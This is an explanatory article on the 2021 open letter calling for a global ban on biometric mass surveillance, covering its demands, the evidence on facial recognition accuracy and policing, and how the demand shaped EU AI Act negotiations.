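# The 2021 open letter calling for a global ban on biometric mass surveillance

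## The letter, its authors and its demands

On 7 June 2021, six organisations published an open letter calling for a worldwide ban on facial recognition and other remote biometric recognition wherever these technologies enable mass or discriminatory surveillance. Biometric recognition means recognising people by bodily traits such as the face, the voice or the way they walk. The six drafters were Access Now, an international digital rights group; Amnesty International; European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of European digital rights organisations; Human Rights Watch; the Internet Freedom Foundation, from India; and IDEC, Brazil's consumer protection institute. The coalition, which EDRi says Access Now led, used the name Ban Biometric Surveillance, or #BanBS.

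Earlier critics of the technology had often asked for less than a ban. Coda Story noted that in 2019 David Kaye, then the UN special rapporteur on freedom of expression, called for an immediate pause on the sale and use of surveillance tools. Amnesty International explained that the partners designed the letter to help groups around the world move from a moratorium, or temporary halt, to a permanent ban. The drafters granted that a moratorium could allow time for gathering evidence and public debate, but they thought the result of that debate was already clear and saw no reason to wait. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst at Access Now, told Coda Story that a pause would leave the cameras in place, and that people would still feel the effect because they could not tell whether the cameras were on.

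The drafters wrote for no particular jurisdiction and left each country to find its own legal route to a ban. The letter's timing was useful in Europe, where the Reclaim Your Face campaign was already collecting signatures for a European ban and the European Commission, the EU's executive, had proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, could amend the proposal and had to agree on one text before it could become law. EDRi planned to show both institutions the new coalition as evidence that the demand had support well beyond Europe.

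### The technology in question

Facial recognition software turns an image of a face into a set of measurements and compares them with measurements on file. The number of files it searches matters for the letter. In biometric authentication, or one-to-one matching, the software compares a face with one stored face to check that the person is who they claim to be, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. In biometric identification, or one-to-many matching, it compares a face with many stored faces to find out who the person is. EPIC (2021), an American privacy organisation that signed the letter, described this as comparing an image to a gallery.

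When police or shops use facial recognition to look for particular people, they compare faces with a watchlist, for example of wanted suspects or people whom staff suspect of theft. Even if the watchlist is short, the search includes everyone who walks past. The United Nations human rights office noted in a 2022 report on privacy that facial recognition in public spaces has to collect and process the facial images of everyone the camera captures, without their consent.

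Identification can happen in real time, as people pass the camera, or retrospectively, when an operator runs recorded footage through the software hours or months later. Real-time identification lets police follow or stop someone on the spot. Retrospective identification can draw on a wider range of sources, and the UN office judged that it can be just as intrusive. The letter does not distinguish between the two, and its proposed ban would apply to both.

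A "publicly accessible space" is any place open to the public, whoever owns it, so privately owned shops and stadiums count as well as streets and stations.

### Who signed

The best figure for the number of signatories at launch is 179, though published counts differ. Amnesty wrote of more than 170 organisations. AlgorithmWatch's *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* reported that the German group and its Swiss sister organisation were joining 177 others. EDRi's headline had it joining 178 organisations, and Statewatch's *The potential for abuse is too great* gave "almost 180". LRWC, a Canadian lawyers' rights group, counted 179 signatories from 55 countries. Most of the disagreement disappears if AlgorithmWatch and EDRi left themselves out of their own figures, since 177 plus the two AlgorithmWatch bodies makes 179, and so does 178 plus EDRi.

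The signatories included individuals as well as organisations. In its launch statement, Access Now described the signatories as over 175 "civil society organizations, activists, and researchers", and EPIC's notice of the same day also included individual experts. A headline figure of 178 organisations is therefore probably a little too high.

The letter stayed open for signature, and the total passed 200 before the end of the year. The list in Access Now's *Ban Biometric Surveillance*, last updated on 21 December 2021, has 193 entries for organisations and about 30 named individuals. One Brazilian research association seems to appear twice, under its Portuguese and English names. Amnesty and EDRi appear only as drafters. Brazil has more than two dozen entries, the most of any country. The list includes privacy groups such as Big Brother Watch and the Chaos Computer Club, as well as two European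 trade union federations, the Rio de Janeiro section of the Brazilian bar, disability and migrants' rights groups, and a campaign against landmines. The individuals include Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh.

### What the ban would cover

The letter, published in full in Statewatch's *Open letter calling for a global ban on biometric recognition technologies* (2021), defines facial and remote biometric recognition very broadly. The definition covers systems that unlock a phone, identify a person's gait, or purport to detect gender identity or emotion. The proposed ban is narrower, mainly targeting one-to-many identification by face, gait, voice, personal appearance or any other biometric identifier where this enables mass surveillance or "discriminatory targeted surveillance". The letter defines the latter as surveillance that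 disproportionately affects the rights of religious, ethnic and racial minorities, political dissidents and other marginalised groups.

The ban does not cover unlocking one's own phone, because that involves no surveillance of a public space. But one-to-one matching is not exempt in general. The drafters warned that authentication systems can enable the same kind of surveillance when they create large, reusable central databases. An identity scheme might check each citizen only against that citizen's own record and still give the state a searchable collection of every face in the country.

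The drafters did not exempt systems that avoid linking faces to names, or those whose cameras process images themselves and send nothing to a central server (processing "on the edge"), though suppliers sometimes present such systems as harmless. A system without names can still pick one person out of a crowd or draw conclusions about that person's character and behaviour. For example, a shop's cameras might label a visitor only as a number and recognise the same number on every return visit. Without knowing who she is, the shop could follow her around the building, keep a history of her visits and treat her differently because of it. The drafters saw this singling out as the harm, and anonymising data or processing it locally would not prevent it.

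The ban also covers biometric categorisation, where software infers a trait such as gender from a person's face or body, and the inference of emotions. The drafters considered the science behind many of these systems so weak that people would be mischaracterised as well as surveilled.

The proposed ban covers both publicly accessible spaces and spaces "which people cannot avoid". The letter's examples are parks, schools, libraries, workplaces, transport hubs, stadiums, housing developments and social media platforms. Several of these are not open to the public in the ordinary sense. A stranger cannot walk into most workplaces, for example, but an employee has little choice about being there.

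The proposed ban covers private operators as well as the state. The drafters were particularly worried about facial recognition companies that compile databases of "suspicious" individuals and share them among many clients. Untrained staff decide whom to add to these databases, without oversight, so a person flagged by one shop may be treated with suspicion in every other shop that uses the same supplier.

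The letter is ambiguous about whether the ban would cover every use of the technologies in public. Its opening sentence calls for a ban on uses "that enable" mass or discriminatory surveillance, which suggests that other public uses might be acceptable. Two paragraphs later, the drafters wrote that the technologies should never be used in public or publicly accessible spaces. The two statements are consistent only if, as the drafters assumed, any system able to identify people in public enables mass surveillance by its design, whatever its operator intends. In that case, the words "that enable" exempt very few uses from the ban. The text has no exception for terrorism, serious crime or missing children, and the drafters maintained that police and border agencies already had sufficient means to keep people safe.

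### What the signatories asked for, and from whom

Most of the demands are addressed to lawmakers, from municipal to national level. The signatories asked them to end public investment in the uses at issue and ban those uses by law. The ban on public authorities would cover surveillance of all public and publicly accessible spaces, including public transport. It would apply to agencies and their contractors, especially in law enforcement, criminal investigation, border control and intelligence. The ban on private entities would cover public spaces and places of public accommodation where the use could enable mass or discriminatory surveillance.

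Several further demands would close loopholes in these prohibitions. A police force that may not run its own cameras could ask a shopping centre for the results from its system, so the signatories wanted to bar government agencies from accessing or using such data, except for audits and compliance checks. They also wanted limits on government access to any biometric information that companies store, and a ban on public procurement of the technology for mass or discriminatory surveillance. Courts would have to exclude biometric matches, and information derived from them, as evidence for prosecuting or detaining anyone, so a police force that broke the ban on use could not support a criminal case with the resulting match.

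Lawmakers would also have to protect people against the use of these technologies in decisions about housing, employment, social benefits and healthcare. The drafters used looser wording for this demand, "protect persons against", than for surveillance, where they wrote "prohibit".

The drafters asked governments to require disclosure to people who were subjected to the technology without their knowledge and had no chance to contest it, and to provide "appropriate reparation" to those it harmed. They set no amounts and proposed no claims procedure. They also asked governments to stop using the technology against minorities and dissidents, which an executive could do without waiting for legislation.

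The letter asks courts and regulators to use their existing powers. It calls on judges to acknowledge the threat to human rights, act to prevent the harm and redress it where necessary. It calls on data protection and consumer protection agencies to use their full authority, including by urging companies to stop.

The signatories asked the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to condemn the current development and use of these technologies for surveillance.

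The letter makes more demands of companies than of lawmakers, and in one respect more radical ones. The proposed laws would forbid using and buying the technology for surveillance, while the letter calls on companies to stop creating it. It also calls on them to commit to this publicly and to delete any biometric data they acquired illegitimately, along with any models or products built on those data. Deleting the models matters because software trained on photographs keeps working after the photographs are erased. The remaining demands are that companies publish reports on all their public contracts for the technology, including suspended contracts and those under negotiation, and that they not retaliate against employees who organise against it.

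The signatories also urged technology workers to organise, with the support of their unions and "to the extent possible", against the development or sale of such systems. They called on investors to examine the human rights effects of their present and future holdings and press the companies they own to stop, and on donors to pay for lawsuits and advocacy. Because nothing compels any of these groups to act, the letter relies mainly on legislation.

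### The UN human rights office and the companies since 2021

The UN office responded within about three months. In September 2021 the United Nations High Commissioner recommended a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, at least until the responsible authorities could show compliance with privacy standards and the absence of significant accuracy problems and discriminatory effects. The letter's drafters had wanted to go beyond this kind of conditional halt. The office repeated the call in its 2022 report and described rules that might follow a moratorium, under which the technology could be used in public only against serious crime or serious threats to public safety, with independent authorisation and regular human rights audits.

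The office has taken a firmer position on protests. When Hungary passed a law in March 2025 that let police use facial recognition to identify and fine participants in Pride marches, Throssell (2025), in *Comment By UN Human Rights Spokesperson Liz Throssell*, said that authorities should avoid using the technology to identify peaceful participants in any assembly, and the High Commissioner, Volker Türk, called for the law's repeal. Independent experts appointed by the UN, who do not speak for the office, have called for stricter limits. In March 2024 a special rapporteur released a toolkit for police that rules out biometric identification of peaceful protesters, according to Biometric Update's *UN says law enforcement should not use biometrics to surveil protestors*. In 2025 a UN working group urged states to draw red lines around AI systems incompatible with human rights, with remote real-time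 facial recognition as an example, as ReliefWeb reported. *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), published in October by Privacy International, one of the letter's signatories, begins with a chapter on facial recognition and its use at protests.

The office's position in 2026 is still conditional. Its report of 18 June recommends that states not deploy AI, or prohibit its deployment, in areas such as policing and border management where they cannot effectively mitigate the risks, according to a summary in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September Türk asked for agreed international red lines, but for AI in general.

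Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had already backed away from selling facial recognition to police before the letter appeared. Isedua Oribhabor, an analyst at Access Now, took this as a sign that the industry knew the dangers, and argued that companies should stop developing the technology. Police could still get it from other companies. The UN human rights office noted in 2022 that thousands of law enforcement agencies had used a tool that Clearview AI built by scraping billions of people's photographs from the internet. CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle* reports that by 2026 the office wanted states to regulate the whole chain of AI developers, deployers and data brokers, and to give supervisors the power to order independent audits of high-risk systems.

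## Why the letter asked for a ban, and the case for limited use

The drafters asked for a ban because they thought no set of rules could make biometric surveillance of public places acceptable. They argued that the people a camera scans, and those whose faces are in the database, have usually not agreed to this or had no real choice. They also argued that people become less willing to protest and speak freely if the authorities can identify anyone in public instantly, even if people only suspect that a system is running. The drafters expected "function creep", in which an operator installs a system for one purpose and then finds further uses for it. They also thought oversight could never be good enough to rule out abuse.

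If all this is right, safeguards are not enough and a moratorium has little point, because legislators would have no acceptable rules to find.

Some of these premises are empirical. Researchers can find out whether people consented, whether cameras keep them away from demonstrations, whether police extend a system to new uses and how often oversight fails. Other premises are moral, such as the view that identifying people in public wrongs them even if nothing further happens. The letter, as published by Amnesty International, also states that "any benefits will always be vastly outweighed" by the violation of rights. Because of the word "always", no number of arrests made using the technology could count against this claim.

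### Consent, wider use and the effect on protest

Britain is a good place to test the factual premises of these arguments. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, police in England and Wales scanned 4.6 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024, though Parliament has passed no law specifically on the technology.

The premise about consent holds up well. When British police search recorded footage, they compare it with custody photographs in the Police National Database. People cannot meaningfully refuse these photographs, and some of the people in the database have no convictions. *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that police inspectors found custody images on file that forces should have deleted. At live deployments the police put up signs, but anyone who objects has to take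 another route or cover their face. A defender of the police could answer that police powers, such as arrest, rarely depend on consent. The lack of consent therefore matters most if scanning people who are not suspects is wrong in itself.

There is also good evidence of wider use. POST reports that British police have run facial recognition searches on the passport database, which holds photographs that over 45 million people supplied to get a travel document. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, and the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, had announced 40 new camera vans to extend it to every regional force. The Home Office's immigration enforcement arm plans to expand its own use at ports. The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, has moved from vans to cameras on lampposts in a pilot in Croydon. This growth supports the drafters'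 prediction that operators who have the technology will want to use it more, although most of the growth is announced policy rather than hidden function creep.

The claim about protest is plausible but harder to assess. The letter states the chilling effect as a fact, without citing a study or offering any other way to judge its size. Police reports on live facial recognition count faces, alerts and arrests, so they cannot show how many people stayed at home. A proper test would compare attendance at similar demonstrations with and without the cameras, or ask people about specific events they had avoided. Hungary's 2025 law, which let police identify and fine people at Pride marches, gave people an obvious reason to stay away. Cameras looking only for wanted criminals would not necessarily deter as many.

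### Accuracy and the number of people scanned

The drafters acknowledged that facial recognition was less accurate for people with darker skin, but they did not base their case for a ban on these errors. They wrote that making the systems more accurate would only "perfect them as instruments of surveillance".

Greater accuracy reduces false alerts but not the number of people scanned. Suppose that 100,000 people walk past a camera, 10 of them are on a watchlist, and the system detects 9 of those 10. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other passers-by, it produces about 100 false alerts, so only 9 of roughly 109 alerts, or about 8%, are correct. If engineers cut the false-alert rate to 1 in 10,000, there are about 10 false alerts, and 9 of roughly 19 alerts, or 47%, are correct. Police would then stop far fewer people by mistake, but the system would still scan all 100,000 faces, as it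 would even if it never made an error.

Real systems can do much better than this. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) describes an independent test of the software that Essex Police use. The test used 2022 video of 401 volunteers walking repeatedly past police cameras in London among ordinary passers-by. The software detected the volunteers 89% of the time. It flagged 1 in 5,700 people who were not on the watchlist when the list held 18,000 images, and 1 in 57,000 when it held 1,800. Police guidance suggests a rate below 1 in 1,000. At 1 in 57,000, the hypothetical crowd would produce about two false alerts, and more than 80% of alerts would be correct.

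These rates depend partly on choices the police make. False matches become more likely with a longer watchlist or a lower threshold, which lets the software accept a weaker resemblance. At the threshold used for the figures above, the laboratory found no statistically significant differences between ethnic groups. At a slightly lower threshold, with the longer watchlist, it judged the system inequitable. The first finding is weaker than it looks, because only three volunteers had a false alert at the higher threshold, even with a watchlist of 180,000, and that is too few to show much about differences between groups.

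University of Cambridge researchers tested the same software with 188 actors during a real deployment. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that it detected only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist at the same threshold. False alerts were extremely rare, but the software was significantly more likely to recognise Black participants correctly, according to Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. A Black person on a watchlist would therefore be more likely to be caught than a white person on the same list, and a count of false alerts would not show this unequal treatment.

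The Metropolitan Police's annual report covers 203 deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, in which cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 2,077 alerts, 10 of them false. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that officers spoke to six of the people wrongly flagged, each for under five minutes, and arrested none of them. Eight of the ten were black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force called this statistically insignificant because the sample was so small. How surprising the imbalance is depends on the racial makeup of the people scanned. If 40% of them were black, for example, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve black people by chance only about once in 80 times.

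More than 99% of the Metropolitan Police's alerts were correct, but this partly reflects how many people on its watchlists walked past the cameras. The British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations and got only one alert, which was false, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). Its share of correct alerts was therefore zero, even though its rate of false alerts per face scanned was about as low as the Metropolitan Police's.

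### A wrongful arrest

Retrospective searches carry a different risk. The software lists the stored faces that most resemble the suspect, so if the real culprit is not in the database, everyone on the list is innocent. The safeguard is human judgement. In its *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025), the Home Office promised that "no decisions will be made by the algorithm" in its planned national matching service. Trained operators check the suggested matches, and an investigating officer then weighs the other evidence.

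That safeguard failed Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer. In January 2026 police arrested him at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited, and held him for nearly ten hours, according to Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*. Thames Valley Police had matched footage of the burglar with a photograph of Choudhury in the national database. Choudhury said the man in the footage was noticeably younger and had different features. The photograph was more than four years old, and the police had it only because of an earlier wrongful arrest, his solicitor explains in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026). The force released Choudhury without charge, apologised, and said racial profiling had not influenced the arrest, according to the BBC's *Mistaken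 arrest victim says police were laughing*.

There is evidence that the problem is wider than this one case. The police inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match is only intelligence, which they must corroborate before acting. In the United States, the ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists cases in several states, including a July 2025 arrest in Tennessee on a North Dakota warrant. The known cases are few compared with the 252,798 retrospective searches that British police made in 2024, but they are a minimum, because a person wrongly arrested may never learn that facial recognition was involved.

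### The case for limited use

The police defend live facial recognition mainly by citing the arrests it has led to. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, Commissioner Sir Mark Rowley said the technology is "actively removing thousands of dangerous and wanted offenders from London's streets". The force has used it to make more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, 24% of them for offences involving violence against women and girls. One man arrested at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival had been wanted for nearly ten years for harassing a woman. In Croydon, fixed cameras led to 173 arrests in six months, while crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*.

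Opponents reply that arrests do not prove a benefit. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026), Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly, argues that without the full cost of deployments nobody can show that they do more for safety than other policing would. She also calls on the force to stop using the technology. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites a Cambridge study that, on its reading, found no noticeable effect on crime. The fall in Croydon is not conclusive, because a comparison with the previous year cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes. Still, some of the people arrested might otherwise have stayed free for years. The drafters' statement that police already have sufficient means does not adequately address this.

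Finding missing people is perhaps the most sympathetic case for limited use. Essex Police say they have used live cameras to find several people who were missing or at risk, and that in many circumstances they consider the cameras "a less intrusive means of identification when compared with alternative policing tactics", in Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026). The Home Office adds that retrospective searches can identify missing or dead people when other methods would not work. Supporters of a ban answer with the drafters' warning about function creep, since the same cameras can find anyone whose photograph an officer adds to the watchlist. Searches for vulnerable people are a small part of live use. Essex reports over 120 arrests and "several" people safeguarded. A five-month trial in Western Australia led to 122 arrests and located 10 people for welfare checks, according to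 Bot Mutiny's *WA Police Facial Recognition Trial Scanned 1.38 Million Faces* (2026). A law that allowed only searches for missing people would therefore permit far less than police now do.

Governments also want the technology to prevent attacks. The French government, for example, argued for using it at the 2024 Olympics on national security grounds. An attack could kill many people, and police who know a suspect's face may have only minutes to find him. But police can use a system in an emergency only if it is already installed, and the drafters wanted to stop this infrastructure from becoming permanent. The cameras also cannot recognise an attacker who is not on a watchlist.

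Supporters of limited use argue that deleting data protects innocent passers-by. The Metropolitan Police say they immediately and permanently delete the biometric data of anyone who does not match. Western Australia Police said they pixelated such faces in real time. Deletion removes one serious danger, a lasting record of where everyone has been. But opponents also object to the scan itself, which deletion does not undo. Civil Liberties Australia complained that police scanned people "with no reasonable suspicion whatsoever".

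The remaining proposal is to control who may use the technology and when, for example by requiring a judge's approval, as the AI Act does for some uses. Rowley points out that a court has found his force's policy lawful and its safeguards clear and effective. But the open letter argues that no safeguards could "ever fully eliminate the threat".

Recent British experience gives them some support. Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports that the National Physical Laboratory tested the national database's search tool and found that, at a lower setting, it produced false matches for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of black subjects. Police forces had successfully lobbied to keep using a system they knew was biased, because a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects, according to Wilding and Boffey's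 *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The data protection regulator learned of the bias only in late 2025 and was disappointed that nobody had told it sooner, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police (ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025)). The APCC, which represents England and Wales's elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had used the technology without adequate safeguards.

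Essex is a more encouraging case for supporters of regulation. The force commissioned the two independent tests, paused its deployments after the Cambridge results and took outside advice on its threshold before deciding to continue. But it had been scanning the public since August 2024, before it had those results. These failures also occurred under weak oversight, with no dedicated law or requirement for a judge's approval, so they do not show that strong oversight would fail.

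### Public opinion

*Regulating AI-Based Remote Biometric Identification* (Kieslich and Lünich, 2024) reports a survey of 983 German citizens, conducted in the summer of 2023 while EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act. Each person saw one of four scenarios, which varied whether identification was real-time or retrospective and whether police used it to pursue criminals or secure a public event. They were then asked how strongly they supported a ban, independent audits and a public register of systems. The scenario made no significant difference to support for any of these measures. People who thought the technology discriminatory were more likely to want a ban, while people who trusted AI or the police were less likely to. Trust had no significant overall effect on support for audits or registration, which suggests that these measures divide people less. The participants were volunteers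 who were not representative of Germany, and the findings are correlations except for those about the scenarios.

More recent British polls show majority support for police use of facial recognition. The Home Office found in 2025 that 64% of the public supported it and 11% opposed it. In London, four in five people supported live facial recognition, and 85% supported it for purposes such as finding serious and violent criminals (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). The drafters had predicted that public discussion would only strengthen the case for a ban, but so far the British public has not moved toward supporting one. Majority support does not refute an argument about rights, because rights are meant to protect minorities from majorities as well as from the police.

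### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree most deeply about whether scanning seriously harms a person when the system finds no match and deletes the data at once. If it does, even a perfect system harms nearly everyone who walks past. Otherwise, the harm falls mainly on people whom police wrongly stop or arrest, and better software and training can reduce it.

The two sides also apply different standards to oversight. The drafters required safeguards that rule out abuse altogether, citing the severity of the consequences. Few police powers could meet that standard. Supporters of limited use accept some risk of abuse if rules and courts can keep it low and the benefits are large enough. Their position depends on the limits holding once the cameras are in place, which the drafters did not expect.

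## How the demand entered the AI Act negotiations

European groups were already campaigning for a ban when the open letter appeared. EDRi published a paper calling for one in May 2020, and the Reclaim Your Face campaign began that November. In early 2021 the campaign launched a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the Commission must formally consider if a million EU citizens sign it.

On 1 April 2021, 52 organisations wrote to the EU's justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, asking him to include an explicit ban in the coming AI law. Statewatch's *To protect fundamental rights, a ban on biometric mass surveillance is needed* (2021) reproduces their letter, which EDRi coordinated. By then, more than 43,500 people had signed the petition, and 116 members of the European Parliament had also sent a letter. The organisations argued that data protection law was not stopping biometric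 surveillance because operators misused its exemptions, for example by claiming that people had consented. In Italy, campaigners had forced the city of Como to shut down a system, but Turin then introduced the same use.

A leaked draft of the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI contained a moratorium on facial recognition, which the Commission removed before publication, according to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021). The Commission presented its AI Act proposal, which contained a narrow ban, on 21 April 2021. The open letter, which does not mention the AI Act, came out almost seven weeks later, so it could only have influenced the later effort to widen the ban.

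### The Commission's draft

Article 5(1)(d) of the proposal prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except for three purposes. Police could use it to search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children. They could use it to prevent a terrorist attack or a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or safety. They could also use it to look for suspects in crimes covered by the European Arrest Warrant that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. Each member state would decide whether to allow these uses. A judge or an independent authority would have to approve each use in advance, or shortly afterwards in an emergency.

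Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, two legal scholars, found three main gaps. First, the draft prohibited using these systems but not selling them, so a European company could still supply a foreign government with a system that police could not lawfully use in the EU. Second, the prohibition covered only real-time identification, so police could record a demonstration and identify the participants afterwards. Third, it covered only law enforcement, leaving out uses such as crowd control and public health.

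The EU's general data protection law narrowed the third gap, because it already applied to private operators. Unless a national law authorised the scanning, these operators would need valid consent from every person scanned, which the two scholars considered effectively impossible to obtain. The organisations that wrote to Reynders had complained about the enforcement of this rule.

The approval procedure was also unclear, because an "individual use" might mean one search for one person or a whole purpose, such as finding everyone on a list of missing children. On the second reading, a single approval could cover a great deal of scanning. The draft did not explicitly require governments to publish how many approvals they gave. Under either reading, police would first have to install the equipment, which could lead to function creep.

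### The regulators and the 2021 resolution

Europe's data protection authorities called for a much wider ban eleven days after the open letter appeared. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) on 18 June. They wanted to ban automated recognition of faces, gait, voice and other human features in publicly accessible spaces "in any context". They also recommended banning biometric categorisation by ethnicity, gender or political orientation, and most emotion recognition.

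The regulators' reasoning was close to that of the open letter. They saw little reason to treat real-time and retrospective identification differently, since identifying protesters afterwards could also deter people from protesting. They thought private security use threatened the same rights as police use. They also doubted that the exceptions would keep surveillance rare, because there would almost always be enough suspects to justify running the system continuously. The Commission had asked for the opinion on 22 April, more than six weeks before the open letter. The regulators may well have known of the European campaign, but they had their own reasons to examine the draft and the expertise to find its weaknesses.

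That October, Parliament adopted the resolution *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021) by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. It called for a ban on police processing of biometric data that leads to mass surveillance in publicly accessible spaces. PSCE's *Parliament votes against the use of AI for biometric surveillance* reports that Petar Vitanov, the Bulgarian Social Democrat who led the work, also described it as a call for a moratorium on police facial recognition. The resolution therefore combined a call for a ban on mass surveillance with the kind of temporary halt that the open letter's drafters thought insufficient. Computer Weekly noted that the resolution was not legally binding. It covered the police and the courts, not shops or stadiums.

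The vote divided Parliament along party lines. The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group, voted against with only seven exceptions, according to *MEPs back ban on AI-driven mass and indiscriminate surveillance* (Rogal, 2021). The Social Democrats, the Greens and the liberal group Renew Europe voted in favour. These three groups later supported a ban in the AI Act.

### The May 2022 letter to MEPs

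On 10 May 2022, 53 organisations asked MEPs to turn the resolution into binding law. In their letter, reproduced in full in Statewatch's *EU* (2022), they mentioned the global letter in one sentence, writing that over 200 organisations "from Burundi to Taiwan" had called for a worldwide ban. They used this to argue that the EU's choice would have consequences far beyond Europe. Of the global letter's six original drafters, only Access Now and EDRi signed the 2022 letter.

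The organisations asked for three amendments to Article 5(1)(d) that would extend the ban to private operators, include retrospective identification, and delete the exceptions. They also wanted the law to define "remote" use as the use of devices installed at a distance that could scan several people, potentially without their knowledge. A warning sign would not exempt a camera from the definition. Unlocking a phone or using an automatic passport gate would remain legal.

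The signatories believed that data protection law already prohibited much of this surveillance, and that a ban with many exceptions would in practice give police a legal basis for it. The draft left each country free to refuse the exceptions, but a government that wanted to use them could point to an EU law that expressly allowed it to.

Reclaim Your Face reports that member organisations from Italy, Germany, France and Belgium also lobbied several MEPs in person that month, including Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal. The two were co-rapporteurs, leading Parliament's work on the AI Act. After the meeting, Tudorache announced that he would personally propose a more comprehensive ban. The Good Lobby's *Biometric mass surveillance*, a campaigner's account, says that 24 MEPs proposed amendments in June for a total ban on biometric identification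 in public spaces.

Tudorache had opposed a ban earlier in the year because he saw a legitimate role for the technology in law enforcement. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* reports that by September he was saying "the mood has changed" and that most of his liberal group, Renew, supported a ban. He said Renew had looked more closely at exemptions for the police and concluded that they would be very difficult to control. The open letter had made a similar argument about safeguards. Renew's support mattered because the group, together with the Social Democrats and the Greens, could put a ban into Parliament's negotiating position.

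### What Parliament voted for in 2023

On 14 June 2023, Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. The summary in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists a ban on real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with no exception for police. MEPs also voted to ban biometric categorisation by sensitive characteristics, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases, and emotion recognition by police, border authorities, employers and schools.

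Parliament's position was less strict on retrospective identification, which police could still use to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's approval. Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that the approval had to come before the search, and that the search had to be strictly necessary in connection with a specific serious offence. For instance, after a murder near a railway station, detectives could have asked a judge for permission to run the station's recorded footage through identification software. They could not have used live cameras to find the suspect the next day, and the railway company could not have run either kind of search.

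Some accounts of the vote blur this distinction. Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reports that the text confirmed a ban on both real-time and retrospective identification, but quotes Tudorache saying that the technology could be used with the explicit authorisation of the courts. Under the text, courts could authorise its use only on recorded footage. Parliament had therefore accepted most of what the 53 organisations asked for, but not a complete ban on retrospective use.

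The EPP had tried to restore the Commission's exceptions for missing people, terrorist threats and suspects in serious crimes, but failed in committee in May and again in the full Parliament. In the debate the day before the vote, recorded in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle (débat)* (2023), the Dutch EPP member Jeroen Lenaers argued that "every second counts" when a child goes missing. Benifei said in his opening speech that biometric surveillance cameras had no proven benefit for public safety. Opposition to the exceptions came from the right as well as the left and centre. Rob Rooken, a Dutch member of the conservative ECR group, opposed both real-time and retrospective identification because he expected any exception to grow.

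Support for the ban was lower than the 499 votes suggest, because MEPs were voting on the whole AI Act. Benifei said a very large majority of the EPP had supported the Act, even though the group had just tried to weaken the ban. The defeat of the EPP's amendments is better evidence that a majority wanted to keep police from using real-time identification.

### How governments weakened the ban

The member states had already moved in the opposite direction in December 2022, when the Council agreed a position that widened the Commission's exceptions. According to heise online's *AI Regulation*, police and immigration officers would be able to use real-time identification on people who refused to identify themselves during a check or could not prove who they were, and prisons and border control areas would not count as public spaces. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Council's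 general approach on the AI Act*, AlgorithmWatch pointed out that the Council's ban still covered only real-time use by law enforcement, and that none of the Act would apply where a government invoked national security.

Germany's coalition had called for an EU-wide ban on biometric mass surveillance, but documents it submitted to the negotiations showed that it favoured something narrower than a full ban, according to Biometric Update's *Germany positioned to dig heels in over EU's AI Act biometrics use*.

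Much of what happened inside the Council was secret at the time. Investigate Europe (2025), a group of journalists, obtained more than 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors. According to these documents, France was particularly determined to protect its security services. On 18 November 2022 its representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted the exclusion to cover any authority acting for national security, not only the military. Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting.

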